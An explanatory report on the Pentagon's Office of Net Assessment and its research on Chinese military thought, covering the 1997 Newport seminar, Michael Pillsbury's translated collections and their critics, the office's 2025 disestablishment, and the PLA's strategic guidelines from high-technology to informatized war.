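# The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment and Chinese Military Views of Future Warfare

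## The Office of Net Assessment and its research on China

The Office of Net Assessment (ONA) is a small Pentagon office that the Nixon administration set up in 1973 to compare the long-term military prospects of the United States with those of its rivals. Andrew Marshall, an analyst from the RAND Corporation, ran it from then until January 2015. For two decades its main subject was the Soviet Union. In the 1990s Marshall turned to China and paid scholars to find out how Chinese officers pictured future wars. The best-known results are two books by the China specialist Michael Pillsbury, drawn from Chinese military writings.

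China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), includes the navy, air force and missile forces. It answers to the Chinese Communist Party, which commands it through the Central Military Commission (CMC), whose members also approve its strategy. Many of the Chinese writings that American scholars read came from the Academy of Military Science (AMS), the PLA's leading research institute on strategy and doctrine.

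### What the office was for

A net assessment compares two sides in a military competition, covering trends, asymmetries and how each side sees the balance. In Washington, intelligence agencies studied foreign forces and mostly left American ones alone, while the armed services knew their own forces and tended to argue for their own programmes. Marshall's office reported to the secretary of defense and was supposed to combine what the two groups knew. *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026), by the Pentagon's Historical Office, Office of the Secretary of War, describes the director's task as comparing the standing, trends and prospects of US military power with those of other countries, to spot threats or opportunities early.

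The office gave opportunities as much weight as threats. In an article carried by the think tank CNAS (2025), Andrew Krepinevich, who once served on Marshall's staff, traces the office to an agreement between Henry Kissinger and James Schlesinger, who wanted an independent view of where the United States held an advantage over the Soviet Union and where it did not. Marshall saw the work as diagnosis and generally left recommending policy to others.

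The office had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million a year. So few people could not read the Soviet or Chinese military press, run war games and study demography by themselves, so most of the money went to professors, think tanks and consulting companies. This gave Marshall access to people who would never have taken a government job. It also made the quality of the research depend on whom the office hired and how closely anyone checked their work, which later became a political problem.

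Marshall's interest in foreign military writing grew out of work on the Soviet Union. American analysts of the nuclear balance typically calculated how many missiles would survive a first strike, then repeated the calculation from the Soviet side with slightly different numbers. In a 1982 article, Marshall objected that this was still an American assessment. Soviet planners probably used different scenarios, counted different forces and measured success differently, and whether they felt deterred depended on their own calculation, however odd it looked in Washington. The error of assuming that a foreign military reasons like one's own is called mirror-imaging.

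Air defence is the usual example. Soviet leaders spent far more on defending their airspace against bombers than an American planner in their place would have thought sensible. An analyst who knew this could argue for keeping a US bomber force partly because it drew Soviet money into defensive weapons, an argument that refining the American calculation would not have produced.

### The revolution in military affairs

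The office also took from Soviet writers the idea that it later brought to its China research. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, and officers around him argued that a "military-technical revolution" was under way. Sensors could find targets deep behind the front, computers could pass on the locations in minutes, and accurate conventional missiles could then destroy them. Soviet officers called this combination a reconnaissance-strike complex. Ogarkov thought such weapons would be nearly as effective as small nuclear weapons. Much of the hardware that worried these officers was American, but they had done more than most Americans to work out how it might change war as a whole.

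After the 1991 Gulf War, in which US forces used early versions of these systems against Iraq, Marshall asked Krepinevich to judge whether the Soviet writers had been right. In his assessment, finished in 1992, Krepinevich broadly agreed with them but stressed that new technology was only one ingredient. In 1940 the French and British also had tanks, aircraft and radios, but the German army beat them because it had built formations and a way of fighting around those machines. Marshall therefore came to prefer the term "revolution in military affairs" (RMA), meaning a sharp change in how wars are fought that occurs when new technology is combined with new concepts and organizations.

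By this definition, the Gulf War was at most a beginning, because American forces had added new weapons to a largely old organization. Another country might learn to use the new technology better than the one that invented it. That possibility made Chinese military thought worth studying in the 1990s, when the PLA's equipment was a generation or more behind. An inventory of Chinese ships and aircraft would not show whether officers were working seriously on concepts and organization.

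### The Newport seminar of April 1997

Marshall held a seminar on China at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, on 3 and 4 April 1997, and its declassified record gives a good view of how the China programme worked. St. Martin and Eustace (1997), in *China Seminar*, summarised the talks for the office under a contract with Science Applications International Corporation. They name the speakers but not the people who questioned them. Most of the speakers were already doing research for Marshall, and one purpose of the seminar was to have them criticise one another.

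In March 1996 the PLA had fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan before the island's presidential election, and the United States had sent aircraft carriers. Several participants admitted that nobody had expected the missiles. One attributed this to an assumption that China cared only about money. Stephen Rosen of Harvard gave a related warning from the Cold War, when American analysts had often misread Soviet leaders' motives and had not always noticed that the United States might not be central to Soviet calculations.

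The researchers had quite different ideas about how to do better. Arthur Waldron of the Naval War College started from Chinese strategic terms. In his account, Chinese strategists keep *li*, or force, as a last resort because they fear exhausting themselves in a long war. *Shi* is the advantage that comes from the position of forces more than from the forces themselves. *Ji* is the turning point at which a small intervention has the greatest effect, and *fa jiao* means attacking an opponent's alliances. Waldron argued that Americans measure victory by physical damage, while Chinese strategists look for *luan*, mental as well as physical chaos in the enemy.

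Waldron predicted from this vocabulary that a Chinese operation would begin by surprise, follow a detailed script and aim at one decisive psychological blow, after which its planners would expect a pause and negotiations. They would leave little room for the enemy's response. This would make them dangerous, because superior American strength would not necessarily deter them, but also vulnerable, because an unexpected counterattack could wreck the plan.

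A participant objected that much of this classical thinking came from Chinese fighting Chinese, and asked whether Chinese leaders would be more careful with outsiders. Waldron said they might be, but that they had an exalted view of their own capabilities and of their ability to manipulate events. This was a large concession, because the old texts describe wars between opponents who shared a language and much of a strategic tradition, and a stratagem that depends on knowing how the other side will react is less reliable against the US Navy. Waldron also described a pattern in China's twentieth-century wars, which is better evidence than the vocabulary, though the summary of the talk does not discuss those wars individually.

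Between 1993 and 1996, Thomas Christensen of Cornell interviewed civilian and military analysts in Chinese government think tanks about the United States and Japan. They feared a rearmed Japan more than they feared the American presence in Asia, although the United States was much stronger. A theory that states simply balance against the strongest power would not have predicted this, and Christensen attributed it to history, geography and ethnic feeling.

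The interviews also showed a change in opinion that a study of ancient strategic terms could not have detected. In 1993 and 1994, many analysts worried that the US-Japan alliance would fall apart and leave Japan to arm itself. By 1996, after President Clinton and Prime Minister Hashimoto had issued a joint declaration widening the alliance's role, they worried instead that the alliance was too strong and that Washington was encouraging Japan to build up its forces. Joint work on missile defence especially alarmed them, because missiles had proved to be China's best means of putting pressure on Taiwan.

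Christensen pointed out that interviews can also be misleading. Most of the analysts assumed that American forces would stay in Japan whatever anyone in Beijing said, so they could denounce the alliance in the strongest terms without any risk of ending it. Their words were therefore a poor guide to what they wanted.

Iain Johnston of Harvard studied what the Chinese government had done rather than what its officials wrote or said. Johnston counted every case involving China from 1949 to 1992 in a collection of "militarized interstate disputes", in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another short of war. Including every case was meant to stop analysts from picking the episodes that suited their argument, whether they thought China uniquely peaceful or a bully.

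| Question | Johnston's result |
|---|---|
| How often was China in disputes? | Most often of all states in 1950; second to the United States from the 1960s, with the gap widening |
| What were they about? | Territory more than anything else, though policy disputes peaked in the 1960s |
| How violent were they? | China escalated to a higher level of violence per dispute than any other major country; the United States was lowest |
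| What changed under Deng Xiaoping? | Fewer disputes than in the 1950s, but about as violent |
| Did leaders start crises to distract from trouble at home? | The data gave no sign of it |

These results are hard to reconcile with some of what Waldron had said the day before. A government that treats force as a last resort should not be the quickest to escalate. His description of short, violent, surprise operations fits the results better. On domestic politics, the two accounts are even harder to reconcile. Waldron held that Chinese leaders kept control of the country by maintaining a high level of tension, and Aaron Friedberg of Princeton suggested that they might stir up nationalism through foreign adventures. Johnston, however, concluded from the record that unrest at home was unlikely to produce more disputes abroad.

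Johnston also doubted that Chinese strategy was as distinctive as Chinese authors claimed, and told the seminar that much of the talk of uniqueness was self-justification. PLA authors who borrowed from Western theory had been criticised for including too little Chinese content, so they presented ideas very like American ones as having "Chinese characteristics". If that is right, an American reader looking for exotic concepts will mistake a difference in presentation for a difference in ideas. This error is roughly the opposite of mirror-imaging, and a real danger for a programme whose founder had taught everyone to expect foreigners to think differently.

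The dispute data also have limits. Johnston noted that states like China, with long borders and many neighbours, tend to have more disputes, so part of the count reflects geography. The series stops in 1992 and covers a period when the PLA had little of the technology that the RMA was about. Still, the data gave Johnston grounds to warn that Taiwan was the most dangerous issue of all, because it combined concerns about territory and wounded status with a belief that force works and a doctrine that increasingly favoured striking first. John Garver, whose paper a colleague presented, had judged that the Taiwan problem was not urgent, because China could take its time wearing the island down.

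The seminar also included a talk by Pillsbury on Chinese views of future warfare and a review of scenarios from a 1996 summer study. Marshall suggested that other countries might use American technology to keep US forces at a distance, which would turn forward bases into targets.

In the closing remarks, one participant estimated that China would have $40 billion a year to spend on new weapons by 2006, nearly the $43 billion that the Pentagon was then spending. The participant assumed that the economy would grow 4% a year, that military spending would be 4% of national product, and that 30% of that spending would go to equipment. These figures imply an economy of about $3.3 trillion in 2006 and $2.3 trillion in 1997, more than double China's 1997 output at the exchange rate of the day. The speaker was presumably valuing the economy by what money could buy inside China, which is a doubtful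 way to estimate spending power for advanced weapons bought from Russia. Others wondered whether Chinese engineers could combine separate systems into a working whole, and how China and the United States were turning each other into threats. One participant reminded the others that the office still had to turn this academic work into fairly specific actions to take now.

Marshall, who spoke last, worried most about how poorly Americans understood the Chinese people. He also worried about what PLA officers would be like and how well the PLA would train them.

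### Later studies and the dispute over contracts

The office continued to stress how little the United States knew about the PLA. It reported to Congress on this problem in 2000, and the Pentagon cited that report at the start of its own reports on Chinese military power in 2002 and 2003. This was a frank admission after almost a decade of commissioned research, though it was also an argument for commissioning more.

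In the mid-2000s the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton wrote *Energy Futures in Asia* for the Office of Net Assessment. The study popularised the phrase "string of pearls" for Chinese access to ports along the Indian Ocean. In 2013 Stefan Halper, an American scholar at Cambridge, delivered a report to the office. *China: The Three Warfares* describes the PLA's use of psychological pressure, media campaigns and legal claims to gain an advantage without fighting.

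Halper's contracts became a scandal for reasons that had little to do with China. He had also been an FBI informant in the investigation of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and Russia. In 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general reviewed four of the contracts, worth about $1 million in total, and found that ONA staff had kept too little documentation to show that Halper had done all the work as required. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote repeatedly to Marshall's successor, James Baker, in 2020 to ask about the contracts and the office's internal controls, according to The Federalist's *Hegseth Guts Pentagon Office That Gifted Lucrative Contracts* (2025), a sympathetic account in a conservative magazine.

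That year Grassley proposed an amendment to cut the office's budget to $10 million. Besides his complaint about Halper, he questioned whether the office was still producing net assessments at all. He cited, among other work, a 2009 workshop on the nature of Americans as a warlike people and a study that tried to diagnose Vladimir Putin from a distance. Neither these projects nor the missing documents establish whether the China research was sound, but an office that bought nearly all its research from outside needed to be able to show what it had paid for.

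### The order of March 2025 and the office's status

On 13 March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office disestablished. He reassigned all its employees and cancelled the related contracts, according to a memo obtained by Breaking Defense (*Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, 2025). A Pentagon spokesman suggested that the office would reopen after a restructuring (*Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars*, New York Times report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2025).

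Grassley welcomed the decision, saying it would save more than $20 million a year. In the article for CNAS, Krepinevich called for an urgent reversal, basing the argument on the office's record in the long competition with Moscow. Krepinevich helped make that record and is hardly a neutral judge of it, but the saving was tiny by the Pentagon's standards, and few other officials there had the job of looking twenty years ahead.

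Money was probably not the only motive. The day after the order, Pentagon staff used the department's "Rapid Response" account on X to accuse the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax". A commentary from Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, RSIS (2025), takes the post as confirmation that politics at least partly drove the closure, which seems a fair reading.

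The public record is less clear about what happened next. The Washington Post reported on 24 October 2025 that Hegseth had restored the office in a downgraded form, reportedly with a smaller budget. Yet in June 2026 the Historical Office still listed the director of net assessment among former and disestablished positions. It gave 13 March 2025 as the end of Baker's term and named no successor among current officials. The entry was in the same place in the August edition from the Department of Defense (2026).

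Both accounts can be true. The Historical Office covers only senior posts and does not claim to cover all of them. It treated another post similarly. When Hegseth stripped the assistant for privacy and civil liberties of the rank of principal staff assistant in October 2025, the compilers ended their list of holders on that date and filed the post under the same heading. The director of net assessment had also held that rank. Most likely, the office exists again, smaller and further from the secretary, but the directorship as Marshall held it no longer does.

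## Translated writings and interviews: Pillsbury's two books

Pillsbury's two books are the main published record of the office's research on Chinese military thought. The office and the Atlantic Council, a Washington policy institute, sponsored the first, *Chinese Views of Future Warfare* (1997, revised 1998). It is a collection of 40 translated articles, mostly by PLA officers. In the second, *China Debates the Future Security Environment* (2000), Pillsbury quotes Chinese authors on the balance of power and the wars they expected in the coming decades.

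### How Pillsbury gathered the material

The first book began with a visit to Beijing in March 1995, when the president of the Academy of Military Science received a delegation from the Atlantic Council. Over four days, the delegation met more than 50 Chinese strategic experts, including the defence minister, Chi Haotian, and obtained 100 military books and journals. On four trips to the academy, Pillsbury interviewed ten senior officers about future warfare and asked them which military authors were the most insightful or authoritative. Most of the articles he translated had appeared in the academy's journal, *China Military Science*, and most dated from 1994 to 1996.

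The same institution received Pillsbury, published most of the articles and helped choose the authors. The authors had written for Chinese officers, and nothing suggests that they invented their opinions for an American translator. But a selection made this way cannot show how common an opinion was in the PLA.

Pillsbury admitted other limits. He had to follow strict Chinese rules on foreign access to military publications. Several officers told him that about 15 of China's best strategists never published openly, and generals could not publish on current military issues. Authors had more freedom to speculate about the future, so he translated that work. He considered the restriction lucky because it led him to a group of writers whom Western scholars had neglected. But it also means that the amount of futuristic writing in the book is a poor measure of how much attention the PLA gave the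 subject.

The collection has four parts. In the first, six authors explain the strategic thought of Deng Xiaoping, taking care to show that Deng had merely "modified" Mao. The second deals with future threats, among them a rearmed Japan and religious conflict in Asia. The third covers preparation for Local War, a short, limited war near China's borders, and includes articles by the generals responsible for logistics, armour, artillery and nuclear missiles. The fourth and longest part, with 16 articles, is about the RMA, and its authors mostly drop the obligatory praise of Mao.

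The 2000 book contains over 600 quotations from more than 200 authors, published between 1994 and 1999. Pillsbury kept his own analysis short so that the Chinese could speak for themselves. He reports interviewing about half of the authors, more than 100 people, on eight visits to Beijing and Shanghai. Elsewhere in the book he counts just over 60 interviews for the same period. *Signal*, the magazine of the American military communications association AFCEA, gave the same figure. Group meetings would explain the difference, but they would also mean that some officers answered a foreigner's questions in front of their colleagues, which is unlikely to have encouraged candour.

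### Wang Pufeng on information warfare

Major General Wang Pufeng, a former director of the AMS strategy department, published one of the articles, *The Challenge of Information Warfare*, in the spring of 1995. Wang begins by quoting Andrew Marshall's belief that the information era would transform war as the cannon and the machine had done. He then describes the US Army's plan to equip a "digitized" brigade in 1996.

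Wang argues that military power in the industrial age depended mainly on how much force an army had, but in the information age it depends more on how efficiently the army can direct that force, because firepower that has no effect is wasted. Wang concludes that China should stop building its forces around massed firepower and concentrate on information technology, information weapons and networks.

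The PLA lagged far behind its likely enemies in all of these and, in Wang's judgement, would for quite some time. He proposed reviving the PLA's tradition of using inferior equipment to defeat a superior enemy, and argued that China should fight in its own way, avoid enemy strengths and attack enemy information systems.

Wang took his examples from American operations. In the 1986 raid on Libya, as he described it, US forces studied their targets, jammed Libyan communications, and destroyed radar stations with missiles that home in on radar signals before bombing five important sites. In the Gulf War they added stealth aircraft and, Wang believed, computer viruses that paralysed Iraq's air defences. The virus story seems to have started as an April Fool's joke in the American magazine *InfoWorld*. Wang also wanted training on simulated battlefields and courses on information warfare in the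 colleges, because a technician at a computer might now be in the front line.

The article shows that a senior figure at the AMS understood by 1995 how much networks mattered and how far behind the PLA was. It is much weaker evidence of a distinctively Chinese view of war, since it opens with the opinion of Marshall, whose office paid for the translation. Wang's mixture of American examples and Maoist slogans also fits Johnston's warning at Newport about Western ideas under a Chinese label.

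An article by Wang Baocun and Li Fei in the same part of the collection owes even more to American writing. Their narrow definition of information warfare is the US military's "command and control warfare," which uses deception, secrecy, psychological and electronic warfare, and physical destruction against the enemy's ability to command. Much of the rest describes American trials. Digital equipment had reportedly cut the time helicopters needed to go into action from 26 minutes to 18, and raised the hit rate of antitank missiles from 55% to 90%. Wang and Li expected the US military to complete its conversion by about 2040. Such an article helps show what Chinese officers were reading and what impressed them, but it contains little about what the PLA meant to do.

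### American decline and a world of five powers

In his 2000 book, Pillsbury found that Chinese authors had remarkably similar views of the future. They expected the United States to cease to be the only superpower and become one of five roughly equal powers, alongside China, Japan, Russia and Europe. They also expected its alliances to fade and thought it would fail to exploit the RMA, in which Russia and Japan would overtake it. Orthodox authors thought the decline would take 15 to 20 years, while reformers thought it might take longer.

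Two Chinese institutes tried to calculate the outcome by scoring each country's "comprehensive national power", a combined measure of economic, military and other strengths. The AMS forecast that China would equal the United States by 2020, with Russia, Europe and Japan at half their level. The civilian Chinese Academy of Social Sciences forecast that Japan would equal the United States by 2010, closely followed by Germany, and that China would come eighth. Neither calculation produced five equal powers, so that idea seems to have come from the Party's official picture of the world. The civilian forecast proved inaccurate, since China passed Japan in 2010 to become the second-largest economy.

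Pillsbury's preface gives the best reason to doubt that the authors believed in American decline. All of them were Party members, and no Chinese author could openly argue that the United States would grow stronger relative to other major powers, or that a world of several powers was unlikely. Pillsbury concluded that when dozens of authors used identical phrases about the future, they were probably quoting confidential Party documents, so the 200 authors may amount to only one independent source.

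Agreement among the Chinese writers in Pillsbury's books is good evidence of the Party line but poor evidence of what they thought in private. The Party line mattered because officers had to argue for weapons and budgets within it. The writers' disagreements are more informative because voicing them carried some risk. Reformers who wrote that American decline had not gone very far were challenging the official view as strongly as they safely could.

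At the Newport seminar, Pillsbury had gone further and attributed five misperceptions to China's leaders. According to St. Martin and Eustace, he thought that they

- overestimated American weakness;
- overestimated American hostility towards China;
- overestimated the future decline of American power;
- underestimated the costs of war;
- miscalculated about regional matters.

He feared that these errors could cause an accidental war or make American deterrence fail.

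For the first misperception, Pillsbury cited Chinese writings on how the United States had won the Gulf War. The 2000 book adds a 1996 volume in which 64 PLA authors listed the weaknesses of the US Army, Navy and Air Force. But officers who may have to fight a stronger enemy will look for its weak points whether or not they think it is weak overall. Wang Pufeng did this while saying plainly that China was inferior. The claim about future decline relies on the subject that censorship distorted most. The Chinese authors worked at government institutes, so their ideas may well have reached the leadership, but quotations from their work do not show which ideas the leaders accepted.

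### Three schools of future warfare

In the 2000 book, Pillsbury divides 55 military authors into three schools according to the war they wanted China to prepare for. The labels are his own. People's War is Mao's doctrine of a long defensive war fought by a mobilized population.

| | People's War | Local War | RMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected enemy | A major power that invades to subjugate China | A neighbour or Taiwan, possibly with American-style weapons | A power with satellites, stealth aircraft and other advanced weapons |
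| Expected length | Many years | Days or weeks | No stated length, but the first strikes are crucial |
| Institutional home | Party officials, the General Political Department, the militia and the People's Armed Police | Most of the high command and the National Defense University | The AMS and the research institutes of the defence industry |
| Share of the PLA suited to it | About 80% | About 15% | A small remainder |

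The shares draw on the work of Dennis Blasko, a former US assistant army attaché in Beijing. They are rough estimates of what units could do with their equipment and training, not of how many officers held each opinion. Most of the PLA still had weapons designed in the 1950s and 1960s, so it was suited to People's War.

Pillsbury thought the schools were competing for money because China could not afford all three of their programs: a huge army backed by a militia, a modern navy and air force for border conflicts, and a leap to entirely new weapons. General Mi Zhenyu of the AMS had argued for the leap in 1988. He estimated that the PLA's weapons were 20 to 25 years behind those of advanced countries and said that narrowing the gap to 10 or 15 years would do little to make China competitive.

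Chinese officers disagreed with one another. Yao Yunzhu of the AMS wrote of "heated debates" before the move towards Local War in 1985. In the first collection, Major General Zheng Qinsheng complained that the army had reached no consensus on where to put its main effort, and that people still preferred hardware to software and the present to the future.

It is less clear that the disagreements produced three schools. The writers Pillsbury placed in each school did not name or answer one another, and when asked they spoke only of differences in "emphasis". Pillsbury replied with an anthropologist's observation that Chinese people in factional disputes often deny to outsiders that the other faction exists. That may be true, but it makes the theory very hard to test, because both open argument and silence would support it.

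His own books give more reason for doubt. A note in the second lists six articles from the first as examples of People's War writing, but the first book put two of them in its part on Local War. It put a third, in which Wei Jincheng imagines hundreds of millions of people fighting through computer networks, in its part on the RMA. The same note lists a book on Mao's strategy edited by Wang Pufeng, whom Pillsbury otherwise treats as an RMA advocate. The schools also overlapped within institutions. The AMS was supposed to be the centre of the RMA school, yet Pillsbury's interviews indicated that its staff had also developed the concept of Local War.

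In the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Summaries of the Articles*, which accompany the first book, Pillsbury found it remarkable that senior Local War authors such as General Fu Quanyou never mentioned the revolution in military affairs (RMA). But Fu was writing about supplies, and Pillsbury himself had arranged the two parts by time, with Local War as the short-term problem and the RMA as the long-term one. An officer planning for the next ten years and one speculating about the next thirty can write very different articles without disagreeing.

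Pillsbury had conceded much of this at Newport. When a participant asked what the contradiction was between Local War and the RMA, he answered that one could hold both views, because a local war might draw in a superpower. He also said that he did not expect an RMA to happen, at least in the near future. Yet in 2000 he described the differences among the schools as mutually exclusive. In *PLA Strategy & Doctrine*, a paper for an October 2000 conference at the US National Defense University, Shambaugh (2000) asked whether an identifiable RMA school existed and whether the PLA's interest in the RMA was having any practical effect. Three lines of argument, which the same officer could combine, fit the evidence better than three camps do.

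### Translation, interviews and deception

Pillsbury warned his readers about several of these problems, including the Party's limits on debate, the difficulty of translation, allusions to ancient statecraft that foreigners miss, and a taboo on discussing China's future role as a great power. He advised modesty about how much anyone could learn from the openly published books and journals he relied on.

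Pillsbury's main example of the translation problem was *sha shou jian*, literally "kill", "hand" and "mace". US government translators had rendered it as "trump card", "magic weapon" or "killer mace". He suspected that the term expressed a concept of winning by striking the enemy's most vulnerable point with a secret weapon, and noted that it appeared both in ancient texts and in the daily military newspaper. But a phrase used in a daily newspaper may simply be a common idiom, in which case "trump card" is a good translation.

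Interviews could also mislead. In 1994 and 1995, AMS officers told Blasko that the PLA had no formal doctrine of Local War. Pillsbury heard much the same and concluded that foreign scholars had perhaps been premature in calling it China's official doctrine. Yet the CMC had already made high-technology local war the basis of its strategic guideline in 1993. Blasko considered whether the officers were deceiving foreigners, but informal conversations showed him that officers in the field did not see the future differently. A misunderstanding is more likely. The Americans had in mind a manual like the US Army's FM 100-5, which the PLA had not written.

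Specialists received the 2000 book well as a collection of sources. In comments printed at the front, Johnston praised its "rich database" but asked how authoritative and influential the individual analysts were, which remains the most important question about the book. Thomas Christensen thought the predictions of American decline would seem strangely out of date to anyone who remembered similar American predictions from the late Cold War. Johnston, Christensen, Aaron Friedberg and Arthur Waldron all supplied comments and had all spoken at Newport, so their praise carries somewhat less weight.

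### *The Hundred-Year Marathon*

The harshest criticism of Pillsbury concerns a later book, *The Hundred-Year Marathon* (2015), in which he argued that Chinese hardliners had misled the West about China's intentions while pursuing a secret strategy to replace the United States as the leading power. In *A Shaky Case for Chinese Deception* (2015), a review for War on the Rocks, Mattis wrote that the book's "sloppy use of evidence" undermined its purpose as a warning to Americans. Blanchette, in *A Secret Plot by an Ancient Civilization to Take Over the World*, called it "a very bad book" and accused Pillsbury of dishonesty or laziness. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Hundred-Year Marathon* (2019) faulted its history.

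Johnston's "Shaky Foundations", published in *Survival* in 2019, examined the sourcing of *The Hundred-Year Marathon*. His criticism carries particular weight because he had praised Pillsbury's earlier work, but it does not show that the earlier work was unsound. The 1997 collection consists of whole articles, and the 2000 book gives a reference for each quotation, so a reader of Chinese can check them. *The Hundred-Year Marathon* is partly a memoir and depends more on Pillsbury's account of meetings and his reading of Chinese intentions.

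If Chinese officials were deceiving Americans as systematically as Pillsbury came to believe in the later book, the officers who recommended authors to him and explained their debates for the earlier books may have been deceiving him too. Comparing their advice with writings meant only for Chinese readers would be one way to find out.

### What open sources still miss

In 2000, the study of the PLA was limited more by a shortage of people who could read Chinese than by a shortage of texts. Shambaugh estimated that 25 to 30 scholars outside the intelligence agencies studied the PLA professionally, and that fewer than ten of them could read enough Chinese to use even a small part of what the PLA published. He proposed hiring about 40 translators, at roughly $2 million a year, to work through a backlog of some 500 books as well as journals and newspapers. He estimated that researchers could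 use published Chinese sources to answer at least three-quarters of the questions he had listed about PLA strategy and doctrine. Many of the best studies were for restricted circulation, but copies had reached American libraries and private collections.

This view was more hopeful than that of the officers who had told Pillsbury that the best strategists never published. Both views could be right, because a textbook can explain how the PLA teaches its officers to plan a campaign without revealing any actual plan.

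Morris (2026) warns in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* that authoritative PLA works are becoming scarce and that organizational reforms have made many of the older ones obsolete. In February 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China issued rules against spreading undisclosed military information online, covering weapons tests, exercises, deployments and the structure of units. Newspapers and journals are still published, but Morris finds recent articles either too vague about wartime use or too full of political jargon to help planners. As a result, outsiders know little about how AI, autonomous systems and hypersonic missiles fit into Chinese campaign plans, and those who guess are likely to fall back on mirror-imaging.

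Morris blames the PLA for most of this, but also wants Washington to reopen its translation service to the public. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service, now the Open Source Enterprise, once supplied scholars with most of their translated Chinese military material. Morris suggests that the Library of Congress could support a revived version. That would help with whatever the PLA still publishes, but not with the manuals it now withholds.

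## Official doctrine: from the revolution in military affairs to intelligentized warfare

Chinese officers who write about future war in journals usually give their own opinions. The CMC decides what the PLA has to prepare for and sets this out in a strategic guideline. Much of what outsiders know about the guidelines comes from M. Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at MIT who has pieced them together from leaders' speeches, biographies and military textbooks.

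### What gives a guideline its authority

While the CMC was preparing the 1993 guideline, General Zhang Wannian, chief of the General Staff, listed four questions that a guideline has to answer: whom China will fight, where, what the war will be like and how China will fight it. According to Fravel's *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2019), the CMC drew up all but one of the nine guidelines since 1949, with the consent of the top party leader. A speech introduces each new guideline to an enlarged meeting of the CMC, which includes the heads of the services, theatre commands and academies. Party committees then pass the contents down to the units. Unlike an article, a guideline can redirect money and troops, because training, organization and operational doctrine are supposed to follow it.

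The report to a party congress also carries great weight, because the general secretary delivers it on behalf of the Central Committee. But it covers the whole country, so it has little room for the armed forces. Defence white papers come from the State Council, the government's cabinet, and are written partly for foreigners. They can confirm that a guideline has changed while leaving out sensitive parts, such as the main direction in which the PLA expects to fight. Textbooks such as *Science of Military Strategy* teach officers how to think about strategy but do not have the force of an order.

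No widely accessible document contains the guideline, even inside the PLA, so scholars often have to infer when it changed. Fravel's 2015 China Brief article, *China's New Military Strategy*, dated one change by counting how often a new slogan appeared in the PLA's newspaper. Of 50 appearances, 38 came after mid-August 2014, which suggested a decision that summer. Fravel later dated the decision to July.

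### From high technology to information

| Guideline | War the PLA must be able to win | Main public source |
|---|---|---|
| January 1993 | Local wars "under modern especially high-technology conditions" | Speech by Jiang Zemin, published in 2006 |
| June 2004 | Local wars "under the conditions of informatization" | White paper of December 2004 |
| July 2014 | "Informatized local wars" | White paper of May 2015 |
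| 2019 | No confirmed new wording; the guideline is "for the new era" | White paper of July 2019 |

Jiang, who led both the party and the CMC, introduced the 1993 guideline with the Gulf War in mind. He expected any new war to be a high-technology confrontation. Fravel counts the 1993 guideline as one of only three, with those of 1956 and 1980, that required the PLA to fight in a new way. He argues that the PLA has managed such changes only when the party leadership was united, which may help explain why almost two years passed between the Gulf War and the guideline.

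All the guidelines rest on "active defence", the principle that China's strategy is defensive but its forces will attack once an enemy has attacked. This principle can be interpreted broadly. *The dragon's new teeth*, an April 2012 article in The Economist, quotes a 2005 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* in which an enemy that offends China's national interests has already "fired the first shot".

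In 2004 "informatization" replaced high technology in the formula. Fravel defines it as collecting, processing and using information in every part of warfare, so that ships, aircraft and ground units from different services can work together in real time. A missile with an excellent guidance system counts as high technology, but in an informatized force an army unit can fire that missile at a ship using a position that an aircraft found a minute earlier.

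The 2014 change removed only four Chinese characters, meaning "under the conditions of". A researcher at the AMS told the newspaper Global Times that the change was qualitative, because information now played the dominant role in war instead of being one important condition. Fravel treats it as only an adjustment. In his account, Xi Jinping, who had become leader in 2012, needed a reason for the largest reorganization of the PLA in over sixty years. The guidelines of 1993 and 2004 had already called for the services to fight jointly, yet in December 2013 Xi complained to the CMC that it had still not solved the problem of joint command. The guidelines are therefore much better evidence of what the leadership wanted than of what the PLA could do.

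The evidence also becomes public late. In June 2019, Fravel described the 2014 guideline to Congress as China's current strategy. The CMC had probably replaced it that January, but the change became public only with the July white paper.

### Checking the interviews of 1995

The 1993 guideline contradicts what senior officers told Pillsbury as late as 1995, that the CMC had not formally adopted Local War. Confusion over the word "doctrine" cannot fully explain a denial about the CMC. The head of the AMS would normally have attended the enlarged meeting, and some of his senior officers must have known what Jiang said there. But the speech was secret, and confirming it to an American visitor would have been risky, so discretion would explain the rest of the denial.

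Pillsbury could not check the denial against a speech that was not published until 2006. But he had published evidence that was more reliable on this point than the interviews. The summaries that the Institute for National Strategic Studies published with his first collection describe Local War as the focus of China's current modernization and note that its authors had held some of the highest posts in the defence establishment. His second book quotes Yan Xuetong, a civilian scholar in Beijing, who wrote that readiness for high-tech local war had become China's current military strategy.

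### When Jiang endorsed the revolution in military affairs

Pillsbury also wrote in 2000 that no senior leader had approved the RMA school. This was only partly right. On 7 December 1997, Jiang told an enlarged meeting of the CMC, without using the term RMA, that profound changes centred on information technology were taking place in military affairs. In an official translation, *Selected Works of Jiang Zemin, Volume II* (2012), he calls this a "historic opportunity" and warns that a slow response would leave China far behind.

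In the same speech, Jiang named high-tech local war as the basis of military planning and insisted that people's war would remain important to it. All three of Pillsbury's supposed schools therefore appear in one speech by the chairman of the CMC. Some of this was no doubt ritual, since no Chinese leader could drop Mao altogether. Still, the three positions are hard to call mutually exclusive when the official line included them all.

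The clearest endorsement came on 27 December 2002, when Jiang told the CMC in *Informationize the Army* (2002) that he had always closely followed "the new world revolution in military affairs". He recalled that during the Gulf War he had urged the General Staff and the AMS to hold conferences on modern warfare, and had attended them. Jiang was describing his own foresight near the end of his career, so this does not prove that he had accepted the whole theory in 1991. The Economist's statement that he put the RMA at the heart of Chinese strategy in 1993 goes too far, because that year's guideline was about high technology.

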